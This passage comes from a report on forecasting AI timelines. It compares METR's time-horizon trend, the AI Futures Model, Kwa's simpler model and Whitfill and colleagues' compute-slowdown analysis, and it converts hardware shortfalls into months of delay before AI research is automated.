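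These inputs gave 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023. An H100 cost about $34,000, including its share of a server, and running it at 40% of its FP16 peak for three years would give 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, almost three times as much. The budget assumption, which started at $61 million in 2023 and roughly tripled each year to reach $550 million in 2025, was more accurate.

Effective compute in this model grows about tenfold a year, so a threefold error in the hardware assumptions shifts the timeline by only five or six months. The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, but its 80% range runs from 2025 to 2084, mostly because nobody knows how much compute transformative AI needs.

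### METR's time-horizon trend

Newer timeline models replace the guessed requirement with a measured trend, usually one from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR runs each AI model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success against task length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

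METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Its revised task suite in 2026 showed faster growth since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on the revision, puts that growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project's forecasters use a doubling time of four to four and a half months.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well as the horizons,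 but this has not been tested.

Recent models have also become too capable for the tasks to measure well. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A forecaster can reasonably use a four-month doubling time, but shouldn't put much weight on the latest data point.

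### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a new model in December 2025. Compute affects its forecasts through training, experiments on new algorithms, and running AI coders. The forecaster specifies how compute and human staff change over time, and the model calculates how fast AI speeds up its own development.

The new model put full automation of coding up to five years later than the *AI 2027* timeline model did. About one year of that delay came from assuming slower growth in compute and staff, and another from counting experiment compute as an input to research. Hardware assumptions therefore mattered, but the largest part of the delay, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

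They had almost no part in the three revisions of 2026.

| Update | Change in the forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Full coding automation moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) | Faster doubling of time horizons |
| August | Slightly earlier | New evidence from coding speed-ups and AI revenue |
| November | AI that replaces all human AI researchers moves to 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic |

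The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives no hardware reason for the April change. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened the doubling time, and Kokotajlo also cut the horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one.

In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody had updated the model's compute path since December 2025. The model therefore did not reflect most of the year's changes in orders and supply, including any that would have slowed the forecast. In the meantime, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had become more optimistic about AI spending.

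The August version did make hardware more important in another way. It simulates the leading developer's training run, so a better algorithm has no effect until the developer has trained a model with it. This slows the later stages somewhat and lets the group test policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Extending recent trends in research ability, staff productivity or the share of tasks that AI does gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. None of these extrapolations includes compute as a separate variable, so they assume that chips will keep arriving at roughly the recent pace. This is fairly safe for 2027 but would be a poor assumption for 2030.

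### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa wrote a smaller model because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and reacts strongly to how the time-horizon trend bends. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes it. Two equations do the work:

growth of software per year = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ ÷ *S*^β

*f* = σ(*v* × [ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*])

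*S* is software efficiency, *C* is compute, *L* is human labor and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so the same labor achieves more as *f* rises. The term *S*^β makes each improvement harder than the last. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches it, so AI never does all of the work. The curve reaches one half when effective compute equals *E*, and *v* sets how steeply it rises.

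In one timeline model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Annual growth then slows gradually, from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Software initially improves 5-fold a year. The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032.

A rough calculation shows why software parameters matter more than hardware in this model. If AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of e^(5.1/*v*) to reach 99%. Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. The rows below assume constant growth, so they leave out both the later slowdown in compute and the speedup from automation.

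| 1/*v* | Compute growth | Growth needed in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.6 times a year | 2,100 times | 3.0 |
| 2.6 | 2.6 times a year | 600,000 times | 5.2 |
| 2.6 | 2.2 times a year | 600,000 times | 5.5 |
| 4.2 | 2.6 times a year | 2 billion times | 8.4 |

Slower compute growth delays the date by about four months here, whereas varying *v* across its range moves it by more than five years. The full delay from slower compute growth would be somewhat longer, because compute also helps researchers improve the software. In Kwa's analysis, *v* and β also change the date most. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a date of 2034. The date moves past 2036 only when a high β is combined with slow automation.

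That ranking partly reflects Kwa's choice to vary the software parameters over wide ranges but keep compute on a single path. Growing 2.6-fold a year for three years would multiply a developer's compute by 18, while this forecast's central case multiplies the world's installed compute by 11 from the end of 2025 to the end of 2028. A leading developer could make up the difference by raising its share of the world's chips by about half. Kwa's path looks optimistic after 2030 because it has compute still growing 1.9-fold a year in 2034, whereas growth in installed compute in the central case has already slowed to 1.6-fold in 2030.

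### Deriving progress from compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives hardware a much larger role. Growth here means the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so halving 3.3-fold growth gives 1.8-fold growth.

The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

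*Y* = F(*A* × *C*)

If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε%, then

growth of *Y* = ε × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

The second assumption is that better algorithms come from experiments, and that compute for experiments, *E*, is what limits them. Ideas also get harder to find as algorithms improve:

growth of *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Suppose that experiment compute grows steadily. If algorithms improve too slowly to keep up, the top of the fraction outgrows the bottom and progress speeds up. If they improve too fast, it slows down. Progress settles at the rate where top and bottom grow equally:

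growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

At recent rates of compute growth, half of this adjustment takes only some months. If developers also keep the split between training and experiments constant, *C* and *E* both grow as fast as total R&D compute, which gives

growth of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Time horizons and R&D compute have both grown at steady rates since about 2019, so ε must have been steady too. If it stays steady, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite 0.95 for λ/β. The product is 0.89, so horizons should grow almost as fast as compute, which roughly matches OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025.

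### What the Llama and Qwen test supports

To test whether ε is steady, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but share algorithms. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. The Llama horizons came from running METR's tasks less carefully than usual, and the Qwen horizons came from other benchmarks.

On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to straight lines with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude of compute. One shared slope explains 91% of the variation within each group of results. The lines flatten at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which wastes some compute in the largest model. Correcting for this raises the explained variation to 95%.

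The test supports a steady link between training compute and time horizon, but only up to the size of the models tested. The whole forecast depends on experiment compute leading to better algorithms, which the test can't show because the algorithms in each family were the same.

Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A value of ε estimated partly on these shorter tasks could be too high for longer ones.

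Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own compute spending and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In their forecast, compute growth stays near its trend until about 2028, then slows. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on that trend.

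Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the work toward them comes after the slowdown. If ε also declines as models grow, as the flattening suggests it might, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. The pattern of delays is more reliable than the exact dates, which depend on an old spending plan made before developers raised far more money.

### Compute or software as the driver

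The derivation does not allow for a purely software-driven acceleration, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Labor doesn't appear in the equation for *A*, so even a million AI researchers would add nothing without more compute for their experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such acceleration begins.

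Evidence from November 2026 suggests that AI R&D may have begun to accelerate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR found no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance.

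In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for the title's claim to be true. Part of the growth in effective compute comes from chips, where progress hasn't sped up, so doubling total growth requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, tripling research output takes 9 times the labor. Cotra also allows for a smaller effect, which gives a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

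Davidson (2026) concludes more narrowly in *Updates from METR report* that extra labor could not have doubled the pace if compute were a strict bottleneck. Experiments could still become the limit later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of the bottleneck argument. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scale, in which case software progress would have to wait for bigger training runs.

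These responses all rest on one report that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic was also buying much more compute, spending more on it in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Davidson says that compute growth has not accelerated, but the public figures are too coarse to confirm this for Anthropic.

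In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes the benchmarks themselves. At 80% reliability, horizons projected from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. These results are compatible with a real speed-up at Anthropic, but they are a good reason to doubt that it carries over fully to messy work.

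The two sides are closer than they look. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which labor has a weight of 0.67 in research and compute 0.33:

growth of *Y* = ε × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of labor)

With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Now suppose that AI multiplies the value of that labor by 10 in a year, as Cotra's estimate implies, while compute grows 3.3-fold. The equation gives horizon growth 1.8 times as fast as before, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues infer. Halving compute growth would then slow progress by only about a quarter. (The formula describes a settled rate, so a single year's jump in labor would take some time to have its full effect.)

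On present evidence, compute still seems to matter when AI does much of the research. But assuming that progress is strictly proportional to compute probably overstates the delay from a hardware slowdown, perhaps by a factor of two. If AI labor stopped improving, the full delay implied by that assumption would apply again.

### Converting compute errors into time

A forecast can be wrong about how much compute exists or about how fast it grows, and the two errors have very different effects. If compute ends up a fixed percentage below the forecast but grows at the same rate, the delay is

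years = ln(forecast compute ÷ actual compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If developers permanently lost 20% of their compute while it grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which sales have grown since 2022, they would reach each level of compute ln(1.25) ÷ ln(3.3) = 0.19 years late, or just over two months. AI ability would be delayed by the same two months if software progress depends on experiment compute, because software would fall behind too. If software kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless, the delay in ability would be only about one month. If compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, the same 20% loss would cause a delay of about six months.

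In the second example, compute starts at the same level but its growth rate halves, from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so it doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, time horizons then double every eight months instead of every four. A milestone that was two years away becomes four years away, and one that was five years away becomes ten. The delay grows for as long as the slowdown lasts.

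The central case includes a slowdown of this size. Installed compute grows 2.5-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2030, which is half the rate on a log scale. If a developer's share of the world's chips stayed constant, its models' horizons would double half as often in 2030 as in 2027, unless AI labor made up the difference.

Applied to the central case, the conversion gives these delays:

| Change | Installed compute | Delay |
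|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra slips a year and Nvidia sells Rubins instead | At most 3% less at the end of 2028 | Under a month |
| Installation takes two quarters instead of one | 20% less at the end of 2027 | 3 months |
| Feynman's cost improvement arrives a year late | 15% less at the end of 2030 | 4 months |
| AI spending stays at $1.5 trillion after 2027 | 16% less at the end of 2030 | 5 months, and growing |
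| The low case instead of the central case | 54% less at the end of 2030 | 20 months, and growing |

Buyers can make up the compute lost to a late chip, but flat spending lowers the growth rate, so the shortfall keeps widening after 2030. The low case also assumes slower improvement in FLOP per dollar, which compounds in the same way. For timelines, the quarter in which Rubin Ultra ships therefore matters less than whether each generation makes compute cheaper and whether buyers can keep increasing their budgets.

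Unit errors can shift a forecast more than any single delay. Comparing Rubin's sparse FP4 speed with the H100's FP8 speed introduces a nearly threefold error, equivalent to about 14 months at 2.5-fold annual growth. Disagreements about how to measure AI ability are at least as large. Naam describes a gap of 33 to 41 times, which is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

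How much the hardware forecast matters depends on when AI replaces human researchers. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, this will happen before Feynman ships, and only the hardware that companies already run or have ordered will be relevant. If Kwa's date of 2032 is closer, most of the training compute for that milestone will come from chips bought after 2028, where the hardware forecast is least certain.
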